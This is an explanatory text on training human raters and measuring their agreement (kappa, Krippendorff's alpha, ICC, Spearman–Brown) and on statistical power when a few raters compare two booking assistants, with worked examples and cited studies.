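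In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two raters to recognise psychological defences, such as denial, in conversations about personal problems. In each of four rounds, the raters independently labelled ten dialogues, then met to review their differences and update the instructions.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.496 | 0.426 | 0.642 | 0.667 |

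Agreement fell in round two after a change to a simpler procedure, which may have unsettled the raters. But each round had only about 115 utterances, so the fall of 0.07 could easily be chance. The later rise is less likely to be chance, though practice, clearer instructions or easier dialogues could all explain it. In the main study, kappa was 0.639, but the raters had suggestions from a language model, which could have led both to the same label.

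In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had the same 25 people label the same 30 dialogues before and after labelling about 175 others. They were looking for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Agreement between raters hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts, and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442.

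Yet the raters' certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, so a booking team should not take growing confidence as evidence that training has worked. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters did become more competent, partly because a language model performed slightly better when trained on their later labels. But the researchers tested the model on labels from the same 25 people, so it may have improved only because the later labels were more like the raters' other labels.

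None of these three projects had an untrained comparison group. Training also does not ensure that raters are equally strict. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three raters' average scores differed by over a point on some criteria despite a calibration meeting.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Research on how people assess job candidates and staff offers stronger evidence. *Trade-Offs Between Assessor Team Size and Assessor Expertise in Affecting Rating Accuracy* (Wirz, Melchers and colleagues, 2013) analyses an experiment in which 383 psychology students and managers watched videos of four candidates for a sales job and rated them. Actors played the candidates from scripts written to show a set level of each skill, so the researchers had scores to check the ratings against.

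The experimenters randomly assigned participants to different kinds of training. In frame-of-reference training, participants learned what each level of performance looked like, rated a practice candidate and received feedback, much as the booking panel would. An untrained group rated the same candidate without discussion or feedback.

Wirz and colleagues then drew simulated panels of up to ten people from each group and averaged their ratings. The table shows how closely these averages correlated with the scripted scores, after conversion from the scale the researchers used.

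| Raters | One rater | Three raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trained students | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Untrained managers | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Trained managers | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In a study by Wirz and colleagues, three trained students were about as accurate as ten untrained ones, which is a good reason to train a small panel. Ten untrained managers were less accurate than one trained manager. Wirz and colleagues suggest that the untrained managers judged each candidate as a whole, and averaging cannot remove a halo effect that all the raters share. Untrained hotel managers might judge booking dialogues the same way.

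Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled many experiments and also found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. It improves some kinds of accuracy more than others, and the kind that Wirz and colleagues measured seems to improve most. Some trials have found no benefit. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect, but a trial this small could miss a modest one.

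### Agreeing on the wrong rule

According to *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference standard than untrained raters' were, and raters closer to the standard were more accurate. But if the standard is wrong, raters will learn to make the same mistakes, so training can make them agree without making them more accurate.

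McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue in *Rater training* that earlier experiments compared training with control groups that were too easy to beat. Teaching raters the standard improved their agreement but not their accuracy when compared with a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings did improve accuracy, especially with feedback. These results suggest that a panel rating booking dialogues should spend most of its training time scoring dialogues and learning which faults it missed.

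If the coordinator had instead accepted the silent correction in the Durham dialogue, the raters might have agreed just as well on a 3. To find out which ruling is better, the team could show the dialogue to 20 people who have not seen the levels and ask them how late the guest can cancel. If 12 answer Thursday, the assistant has misled them and a 1 is fair. If all 20 answer Wednesday, the new rule lowers the score for a harmless fault.

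Reusing training dialogues in the main study also inflates agreement. If raters agree on all 12 dialogues they have already discussed and on 70% of 28 new ones, their overall agreement is 79%. *Sell More, Play Less* excludes its training dialogues from all results for this or a similar reason. Using only new dialogues solves this problem, but agreement on them won't reveal a bad ruling from training, because the raters will apply it to the new dialogues too.

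Reference scores help if they are based on facts. For example, if a developer has changed "£10" to "free" in a reply about parking, anyone can confirm the conflict by checking the hotel's record. The score it should get still depends on the levels of the rating scale, so the team should check both how many planted conflicts the raters find and what scores they give.

To find out whether the training helped, the team can recruit six people and draw lots to decide which three to train. All six score the second set of 12 dialogues, using the same level descriptions. If four of the dialogues contain one planted conflict each, each group of three raters has 12 chances to find one. If the trained raters agree with one another more often but both groups find nine, the training has produced agreement without making the raters better at spotting conflicts. If the trained group finds 11 and the untrained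 group seven, the training may have helped, but a difference that size could still be chance. To be sure, the team would need more planted conflicts and preferably more raters.

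## Measuring how far the raters agree

After training, the three raters score the 100 booking dialogues, and the team checks how closely their scores match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of dialogues that get the same score from different raters. The team can count the dialogues on which all three raters agree, or work out the percentage for each pair of raters and average the results. The York dialogue's consistency scores were 2, 1 and 2, so only one of the three pairs agreed.

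Readers understand a percentage immediately, but it can be high simply because the raters give almost every dialogue a 3.

### Two criteria with 90% agreement

Suppose two raters score 100 dialogues and never give a 1:

| | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Both give a 3 | 90 | 45 |
| Both give a 2 | 0 | 45 |
| Only rater 1 gives a 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater 2 gives a 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
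| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language-model judges, gives the usual method for finding expected agreement, which is to multiply the two raters' shares for each level and add the products. For fluency, each rater gives a 3 to 95% of dialogues and a 2 to 5%. If they scored at random in those proportions, both would give a 3 to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of dialogues and a 2 to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for an expected agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For consistency, each rater uses 2 and 3 equally often, so expected agreement is only 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

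The second row of the table accounts for the difference. When one rater gave a dialogue a 2 for consistency, the other did too nine times out of ten. For fluency, the raters gave ten 2s in total but never to the same dialogue, so the fluency scores don't help the team identify which dialogues are hard to understand.

High agreement with a low kappa is called the kappa paradox, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Some researchers treat it as a defect of kappa and use another measure. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00, so the study also reports Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one score dominates. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses PABAK, a version of kappa that depends only on observed agreement and the number of levels.

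In the booking example, PABAK is 0.85 for both criteria, and AC1 is 0.90 for fluency and 0.87 for consistency. Both measures reflect how often the raters matched, but neither shows that they never agreed on a fluency fault. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) argues for keeping kappa in such cases. Its two sets of labels agreed 95.1% of the time, but chance would have produced 93.0% agreement. The paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

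Kappa seems the better measure when the aim is to tell dialogues apart, but it is unstable with so few low scores. If both raters had given a 2 to two of the ten disputed dialogues, kappa for fluency would have risen from −0.05 to 0.29. A value near zero may mean that the raters cannot recognise unclear replies, or that the dialogues contain hardly any.

The team can test whether the raters recognise unclear replies by writing some dialogues that contain them and mixing these in with the rest. If the raters agree on the planted dialogues, they can recognise the fault, and the assistants probably don't give unclear replies often. The team should analyse the planted dialogues separately, because obvious faults raise agreement.

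For fluency, the study should report the counts in the table as well as the percentage and kappa. "The raters agreed on 90 dialogues, and gave all of them a 3" is more informative than either figure alone.

### Near misses and a third rater

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 3. Weighted kappa, in the version that King and Flanigan used, counts the second four times as heavily. Suppose two raters score 100 dialogues and agree on 90, giving 20 of them a 1, 30 a 2 and 40 a 3. If they split between 2 and 3 on the other ten, with each rater giving the higher score five times, weighted kappa is 0.91. If they split between 1 and 3 instead, it is 0.70. Ordinary kappa is 0.84 in both cases.

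Both kinds of kappa compare two raters, so a panel of three has three values, which can show whether one rater disagrees with the other two. In *RECOM* (2026), three language models judged answers to questions from Reddit. Their weighted kappa on faithfulness was 0.88 for one pair of judges and 0.80 for another. Fleiss' kappa gives a single figure for three or more raters, but it ignores the order of the rating levels.

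Krippendorff's alpha also gives a single figure, and it can take account of the order. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Here is the calculation for four dialogues, the first of which is the York booking:

| Dialogue | Three raters' scores | Average squared difference between pairs |
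|---|---|---|
| York | 2, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| Second | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Third | 3, 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| Fourth | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.33. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all 66 possible pairs of the 12 scores, regardless of which dialogue they belong to. This is 1.62, so alpha is 1 − 0.33 / 1.62 = 0.79. A negative alpha means that the raters agree less than they would by chance.

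The interval version of alpha squares the differences between ratings, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. The ordinal version calculates the distance between two levels from how often the raters used them and any levels in between. In Krippendorff's example, with four raters and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 if the levels are treated as just names, 0.815 with the ordinal version and 0.849 with the interval version, so researchers have to state which version they used. Alpha also allows for gaps in the ratings, as when a rater marks that the hotel's record is missing.

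For three raters and ordered scores from 1 to 3, ordinal alpha is the best single figure, but its weighting of disagreements depends on how common each score is. In the hypothetical study, the 300 consistency scores comprise 33 1s, 111 2s and 156 3s. Ordinal alpha therefore counts a split between 2 and 3 about 3.4 times as heavily as a split between 1 and 2, even though raters who split between 1 and 2 disagree about whether a guest might pay the wrong price. The team can also calculate interval alpha to see whether the result changes much.

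The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates reliability directly. It also assumes evenly spaced levels.

| Measure | Raters | Do near misses count for less? | Main use for the booking panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any number | No | Showing readers how often scores match |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Yes-or-no labels, such as "contains a contradiction" |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Yes | Finding a rater who differs from the other two |
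| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Any number, with gaps | Yes | The main figure for each criterion |
| Intraclass correlation | Any number | Yes | Detecting severity and planning the size of the panel |

### Severity and order

Suppose rater 1 gives 50 dialogues a 3 and the other 50 a 2, and rater 2 scores every dialogue one point lower. They never give the same score, and alpha is about 0, even though they completely agree on which dialogues are better and differ only in severity.

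Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating three versions of the ICC to detect differences in severity. For these two raters, the classical version is about 0.01, the "absolute agreement" version is 0.34, and the "consistency" version, which ignores severity and is unrelated to the consistency criterion, is 1.00. If the three are nearly equal, the raters are about equally severe. If the consistency version is clearly higher than the absolute agreement version, the raters differ in severity and the classical version is misleading.

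Raters may differ in how severely they score or in which dialogues they consider better, and the two problems have different remedies. Differences in severity do little harm to the comparison between assistants in a crossed design, where every rater scores the same dialogues. In a nested design, where each rater scores a separate set, the assistant scored by the severe rater looks worse, but the team can correct the scores if the sets are similar enough. If raters disagree about which dialogues are better, no adjustment to the scores will help, and the level descriptions probably need revising.

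A rank correlation such as Spearman's can also separate the two problems, because it compares only the order of the scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, reports both alpha and Spearman's correlation for three language-model judges. The two values were nearly identical, which suggests that low agreement on some measures did not arise merely because some judges gave lower scores than others.

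A fuller method is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the severity of each rater along with the quality of each item. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. Adapted to booking dialogues, the model is:

log(chance of the higher level / chance of the lower level) = quality of the dialogue − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

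If the right-hand side equals 1 for a rater of average severity choosing between a 2 and a 3, the odds of a 3 are 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. For a rater one unit more severe, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability of a 3 is 50%.

The model treats each rater's severity as fixed, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that severity can drift and needs monitoring. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on analysing ratings, recommends this model for finding severe or erratic raters, and generalizability theory, which divides up the variation in scores, for deciding how many raters a study needs. For three raters who have all scored the same 100 dialogues, a table of each rater's averages and the rank correlation between each pair will usually be enough.

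### Three raters and a voice agent

In July 2026, Sayyad and colleagues at the software company Salesforce reported a study showing how these problems can combine. Three outside raters listened to 209 recordings of a customer-support voice agent: 152 ordinary conversations covering a range of accents and conditions, and 57 clips to which the researchers had added faults such as noise or silence. Each rater gave every recording eight scores from 1 to 5, making 5,016 scores in all. The raters worked from written descriptions of levels 1, 3 and 5. Before starting, they each scored five recordings and met with a moderator to discuss the differences.

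Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can process sound directly, scored the same recordings. The researchers wanted to know whether it could replace a human rater.

| Criterion | Ordinal alpha, raters | Each rater's average | Average rank correlation between raters | All three raters within a point of one another | Judge within a point of the raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 0.04 | 4.95, 4.98, 4.70 | 0.08 | 88.5% | 92.3% |
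| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 0.01 | 4.37, 4.85, 4.91 | 0.09 | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Audio clarity | 0.03 | 3.66, 4.78, 4.56 | 0.47 | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| Overall speech quality | −0.01 | 3.83, 4.68, 4.64 | 0.11 | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| Matching the caller's pace | 0.08 | 4.00, 4.44, 3.66 | 0.17 | 54.5% | 48.8% |
| Natural intonation | −0.05 | 3.56, 4.60, 3.67 | 0.11 | 52.2% | 67.5% |
| Clarity of speech | −0.15 | 3.74, 4.71, 4.85 | 0.01 | 50.7% | 90.9% |
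| Sound during interruptions | 0.05 | 3.43, 2.24, 3.92 | 0.25 | 17.7% | 60.3% |

Alpha never rose above 0.08. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, writing that the panel "agrees on the vast majority of sessions" and that alpha is near zero because the scores hardly vary. Their main example is clarity of speech, where alpha was −0.15 despite 90.9% agreement within one point.

But the 90.9% comes from comparing the judge with the average of the three raters, so it is weak evidence of whether the raters agreed with one another. If they give a recording 3, 5 and 5, the average is 4.33, and a judge that gives it a 4 or a 5 is within a point of that average, even though one rater is two points below the others. For clarity of speech, all three raters were within a point of one another on only 50.7% of recordings.

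The ceiling explanation fits the handling of accents, where all three averages were at least 4.70 and the raters were within a point of one another on 88.5% of recordings. It doesn't fit the sound during interruptions, where the overall average was 3.20 and the raters were within a point of one another on only 17.7%.

Much of the disagreement on that criterion came from some raters scoring more harshly than others. The second rater averaged 2.24 and the third 3.92, yet their scores had a rank correlation of 0.41, the highest of any pair. Rater averages differed by more than a point on four of the eight criteria.

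Severity can also push alpha below zero. If one rater always gave a 4 and the other two always gave a 5, every recording would get the same three scores and the raters would never all agree, so alpha would be about −0.5. Clarity of speech looks like a milder case, since one rater's average was about a point below the others'.

Differences in the raters' severity also can't fully explain the low agreement, because they hardly affect rank correlations, and most of the rank correlations were low too. The researchers acknowledge that the raters disagreed about what the criteria meant for overall speech quality and matching the caller's pace. The ceiling, severity and unclear criteria therefore all seem to have contributed, in different proportions for each criterion.

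Audio clarity had the highest correlation, 0.47, but most of it came from the clips with added faults. In the ordinary conversations alone, the correlation was 0.07 and alpha was −0.29. The raters could recognise bad sound, but they could not agree on which of the ordinary recordings sounded slightly better.

These results make the comparison with the judge hard to interpret. On five of the eight criteria, the judge's average rank correlation with the raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with one another. The researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the data. On those five criteria, the raters' correlations with one another were between 0.01 and 0.17, so a judge could match them even if its scores had almost no relation to which recordings were better.

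The added faults were a harder test. When the researchers distorted the agent's voice by cutting off the loudest parts, the raters lowered their average score for audio clarity by at least a point on all eight clips tested. The judge did so on none, but it lowered its scores for intonation and overall quality on four. Across 48 combinations of fault and criterion, the judge was significantly more sensitive than the raters on four and less sensitive on three. Under a stricter test that allowed for both having scored the same clips, only two differences remained, and the raters were more sensitive in both. With seven or eight clips per combination, the study could have missed many other differences.

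Models can also differ in how harshly they score. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored audio clarity 1.52 points below the raters' average, although its rank correlation with them was close to that of the original judge. Sayyad and colleagues conclude that a judge can act as a fourth rater or a substitute on some criteria, with human checks on the rest. The evidence is stronger for using a judge to flag suspicious recordings than for replacing a person's scores with its own.

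### What two more raters add

Alpha describes how well single raters' scores match, but a study usually reports the average of three raters, which is more reliable. Suppose one rater's scores have reliability *r*. A share *r* of their variation comes from real differences between dialogues and 1 − *r* from noise. Averaging *k* raters leaves the real differences unchanged and divides the noise by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

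reliability of the average = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

With *r* = 0.30 and three raters, the reliability is 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56. One can also solve the formula for the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability. For 0.75, *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, gives this number as 3(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up.

| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three raters' average | Raters needed for 0.75 |
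|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 22 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |

Rating 100 dialogues at five minutes each would take three people a total of 25 hours, seven people about 58 hours, and 22 people 183 hours. Some teams could manage seven raters. But if a criterion's reliability is only 0.12, it makes more sense to rewrite the level descriptions or count specific faults than to recruit 19 more raters.

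The formula predicts well when its assumptions hold. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) tested it on ratings of how similar two words are. A prediction based on two ratings per word pair closely followed the reliability measured directly. Measuring the reliability of a 13-rater average directly takes 26 ratings per pair.

The formula's main assumption is that new raters are as reliable as the existing ones and agree with them equally well. For this reason, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which combines five language-model judges from different companies, treats the result as an upper bound. Raters also have to work independently. If they share a halo effect or a mistaken rule from training, the formula counts their shared error as a real difference between dialogues.

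High reliability within one panel does not guarantee that another panel would give similar ratings. For the fluency of news summaries, Narayanan estimates the reliability of a single expert at 0.73 and of a single crowdworker at 0.48. Averaging the ratings within each panel raised the reliability of both above 0.8, but the two panels' averages were almost unrelated.

### Thresholds and margins of error

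Researchers often describe an agreement figure as "good" or "poor", but the label depends on the scale they use. For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows Koo and Li, who call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, which rates medical guidelines, calls values of 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent. An ICC of 0.76 is therefore good on the first scale and excellent on the second.

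Many studies interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's 1977 labels, where 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and "almost perfect" begins at about 0.80. For alpha, *RECOM* requires at least 0.80. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) had three crowdworkers make each judgement about dialogues with recommendation systems. Joko describes their average alpha of 0.436 as moderate, although it is far below the minimum that *RECOM* requires.

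None of these thresholds depends on how the scores will be used. A team needs a highly reliable average for each dialogue to pick out the ten worst for repair, but can often manage with less reliability if it only wants to compare two assistants. It is therefore better to report the reliability figure and how the scores will be used than to choose a label.

An agreement figure from a small sample can also be far off. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, had two experts independently rate five interpreters' performances before the main study. For language quality, the ICC was 0.926, which is excellent on Koo and Li's scale, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.270 to 0.992. Koo and Li advise judging reliability by the interval, so Ding describes the agreement as anywhere from poor to excellent.

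Software such as *krippendorffsalpha* can calculate a confidence interval for alpha by bootstrapping. The program draws 100 dialogues at random, with replacement, from the original 100, recalculates alpha, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to draw each dialogue with all its scores, because alpha depends on comparing the scores that different raters gave the same dialogue.

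Kappa for the two raters' consistency scores was 0.80, and a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. This interval accounts for chance in the selection of dialogues but not of raters, so another pair could agree much less.

### Noisy dialogues and steadier averages

A system's average score can be stable even when raters agree poorly on single dialogues, because much of the noise cancels out over many dialogues. Suppose consistency scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a single rater's reliability is 0.30. The noise in one dialogue's three-rater average is then about 0.34 points, large enough to make an acceptable dialogue look good. Over 50 dialogues, the noise in the system's average falls to 0.34 / √50, or about 0.05 points.

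Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, compared ten chat systems two at a time, usually with three crowdworkers choosing the better reply to each prompt or declaring a tie. Fleiss' kappa was only between 0.1 and 0.5, but with 200 or more prompts per comparison, they could still rank systems with statistical significance.

Joko's results show a similar gap between single judgements and averages. An automatic judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.55 to 0.58 for single replies and dialogues. The correlation was 0.92 when Joko compared the rankings of nine whole systems. Joko warns that agreement on rankings is less informative, especially when systems are close in quality.

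Averaging over more dialogues does not remove the effect of the raters' own tastes, and careless raters can also distort a result. Lee and colleagues ran one comparison in which the chatbot Blender unexpectedly lost by 2% to a weaker system. They found 54 cases where crowdworkers had chosen a clearly worse reply, all from the same seven people, who seemed to be guessing. The whole study used roughly a thousand workers, whereas in a panel of three, one careless rater supplies a third of the scores.

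## Comparing two systems with only a few raters

In the hypothetical study, assistant A scores 0.14 higher than assistant B for consistency and 0.12 lower for engagingness. Each average comes from 150 scores, 50 from each of three raters. These scores are not independent, because a rater who likes A's manner may favour it across many goals.

Suppose each rater's average for A, minus the same rater's average for B, comes out like this:

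| A minus B | Consistency | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Rater 2 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Rater 3 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Average | +0.14 | −0.12 |

### Three votes

The simplest way to account for the number of raters is to give each of them one vote. If people in general had no preference, each rater would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of all three favouring the same assistant would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there is no real preference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Five unanimous raters give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so a significant result requires at least six raters.

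The sign test does not account for how large the differences are or how many goals each vote is based on. Three raters who put B ahead by 0.12 give the same p-value as three who put it ahead by 1.2.

A t-test on the three differences does use their size. It gives p = 0.23 for consistency, where rater 3 saw no advantage for A, and p = 0.009 for engagingness, where the raters nearly match. The second figure can't be trusted, because some of that close match is luck. Each rater makes random errors, so even raters with identical tastes would probably differ by more than these three did. All three also scored the same 50 goals. If those goals suited B, every rater would lean towards B, and a t-test on the raters' differences could not detect it.

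### Raters, goals and leftover noise

A better calculation allows for chance in the choice of both raters and goals. For each goal, it takes each rater's score for A's dialogue minus the same rater's score for B's, which cancels out the rater's general severity. With R raters and G goals, this gives N = R × G paired judgements.

Each paired judgement is then the sum of four parts: the true average difference between the assistants, the rater's personal leaning towards one of them, the extent to which the goal suits one of them, and leftover noise. If the last three vary independently around zero, with variances v_r, v_g and v_e, averaging divides each variance by the number of separate values that went into the average. The squared standard error of the A–B difference is therefore:

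SE² = v_r/R + v_g/G + v_e/N

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the difference a study finds and the true difference. With invented variances of 0.04 for raters, 0.36 for goals and 0.49 for noise, three raters and 50 goals give a total variance of 0.04/3 + 0.36/50 + 0.49/150 = 0.0238. The SE is the square root of this, 0.154, which is larger than A's lead of 0.14.

If the 150 judgements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.89/150) = 0.077, half as large. The 150 judgements from these three people therefore give about the same precision as 37 judgements from 37 different people, each judging a different goal.

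More than half of the 0.0238 comes from the raters, and adding goals does nothing to reduce that part:

| Raters | Goals per rater | Goals in total | Paired judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50, all shared | 50 | 150 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 500, all shared | 500 | 1,500 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Unlimited, all shared | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.115 |
| 6, in two groups of three | 25, shared within the group | 50 | 150 | 0.131 |
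| 15, in five groups of three | 10, shared within the group | 50 | 150 | 0.115 |
| 15, working separately | 10, not shared | 150 | 150 | 0.091 |

Rating ten times as many goals would take each rater about 83 hours instead of 8 and reduce the standard error by less than a quarter. Spreading the original 150 judgements over 15 people would reduce it more, without adding to the total reading time.

A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the result. With three raters it extends 4.30 standard errors, because three people give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. Adding more goals therefore cannot shrink the interval below about 4.30 × 0.115, or ±0.50 points. For 15 raters with separate goals, the multiplier is 2.14 and the interval is about ±0.20 points.

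These figures depend on the invented variance for raters, which is realistic for at least some studies. Card and colleagues estimated such variances from several large collections of ratings of machine-written text. In their high-variance setting, raters' leanings had a standard deviation of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 3, or a variance of 0.048. In their low-variance setting, the standard deviation was 0.08 points on the 1 to 3 scale, which would reduce the limit for three raters from ±0.50 to ±0.20. Good training might lower the variance that far, but A's lead would still be inside the interval.

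### Finding a difference that isn't there

Ordinary tests leave out the rater term, so they produce too many false positives. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) measured how often this happens. They first had 60 crowdworkers rate summaries of 100 news documents for coherence and repetition. Each document had five summaries, four from programs and one human-written reference. Each crowdworker rated all five summaries of five documents, and three people rated each summary.

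Steen and Markert used these ratings to estimate how much the crowdworkers differed in severity and in which programs they preferred. They then simulated ratings in which the programs were equally good on average but the raters kept their individual preferences. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A sound test with a threshold of 0.05 should find a false difference in 5% of such studies.

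When the same three people made all the judgements, the ordinary tests found a difference between the systems in about 40% of cases where none existed. With 60 people, the false-positive rate was only about three percentage points too high. The t-test and a randomisation test both had this problem, so switching from the t-test to a randomisation test, which does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, does not solve it.

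The simulations were based on how untrained crowdworkers rated summaries on a seven-point scale, and a trained panel might do better. But the variances invented for the booking study give a similar figure. If A and B were equally good, a test that treated the 150 paired judgements as independent would give a false positive about one time in three.

This mistake is easy to miss in published work because papers often leave out the number of raters. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019 fully described who judged what. "Three ratings per summary" can mean that three people each rated every summary or that 300 people each rated one, and the evidence is much stronger in the second case.

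### Missing a difference that is there

A test that accounts for differences between raters avoids most false alarms, but with a small panel it will miss many real differences between systems. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. Card and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that 65% of people prefer to its rival. A study that asks 100 people which system they prefer has over 80% power, while one that asks 25 has about 30%.

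For rating studies, they simulated raters, items and systems with the variances described above, and counted how often a mixed-effects model found the difference. The most common design in their survey, with three raters and 100 items, had too little power in the high-variance setting unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 3, that is 0.4 points, nearly three times A's lead. In the low-variance setting, a study with 100 items needed at least ten raters to detect a difference of 0.05 of the range, or 0.1 points.

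Even these results are probably optimistic for three raters. The simulations used the large-sample cut-off for significance, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. If raters' leanings were the only source of error, that cut-off would produce false positives about 19% of the time with three raters, instead of 5%. A stricter cut-off would reduce both false positives and power.

The result is similar for the booking study. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.8 × 0.154 = 0.43 points. If A's true lead is 0.14 points, the study has only about a 15% chance of detecting it, even with the lenient cut-off.

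Low power also distorts significant results. With a standard error of 0.154, only a lead of 0.30 or more is significant, so a study that correctly found A better would report at least twice A's true lead. If teams publish only their significant results, readers will expect larger improvements than repeat studies find.

Some differences are too small for any affordable panel to detect. B leads A by 0.02 for fluency, which is 1% of the scale's range. Detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 judgements from a perfect annotator, defined as one whose scores contain no noise. This figure comes from *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) and is cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of problems in evaluating generated text. Wei and Jia also found that automatic measures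 can pick the better translation system more often than people do when the gap is small or the judgements are few. People's scores were right on average but varied much more than those of the automatic measures, which were biased.

### More raters per dialogue, or fewer

Card and colleagues recommend larger studies, particularly with more raters per item, while Steen and Markert recommend collecting only one judgement per summary. Both recommendations would still increase the total number of raters. In Card and colleagues' simulations, every rater scores every item, so increasing the raters per item from three to ten increases the total by the same amount. Steen and Markert keep the number of judgements fixed and divide them among more people, who no longer need to score the same summaries.

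Steen and Markert compared a crossed design with a nested one, in which no two raters share an item. For the same number of judgements, the nested design always had more power, especially in small studies, and its system averages were at least as close to those of the full study. Each rater still judged every program's summary of each document they were assigned. In the booking study, each rater must likewise score both assistants on every goal in their set, so that the rater's severity cancels out of the comparison.

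Steen and Markert's data also show that many raters together can produce steady average scores despite poor agreement. Alpha for coherence was only 0.22, but when the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into two halves with no raters or documents in common, the programs' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Each half contained roughly 30 people, so a panel of three should not expect such steady averages.

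Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, confirm that ignoring raters' habits makes a study look stronger than it is, but their advice on raters per item needs care. They resampled existing ratings to imitate new studies. In one collection, the same 123 people had rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. When the researchers drew ratings for each conversation separately, as though from new people each time, a comparison of two simulated models with 5,000 ratings gave p = 0.019. When they drew people and kept all of each person's ratings, p rose to 0.045. In a collection of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to as many as 2,500.

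Pandita and colleagues conclude that datasets should have more raters per item. Some of their measures compare a model with the spread of people's answers to each item, and one or two answers are too few to estimate that spread. Comparing two average scores doesn't require that estimate. In the collection of comments, one rater per item was enough for the simplest measure, the share of items on which the model matched the most common answer.

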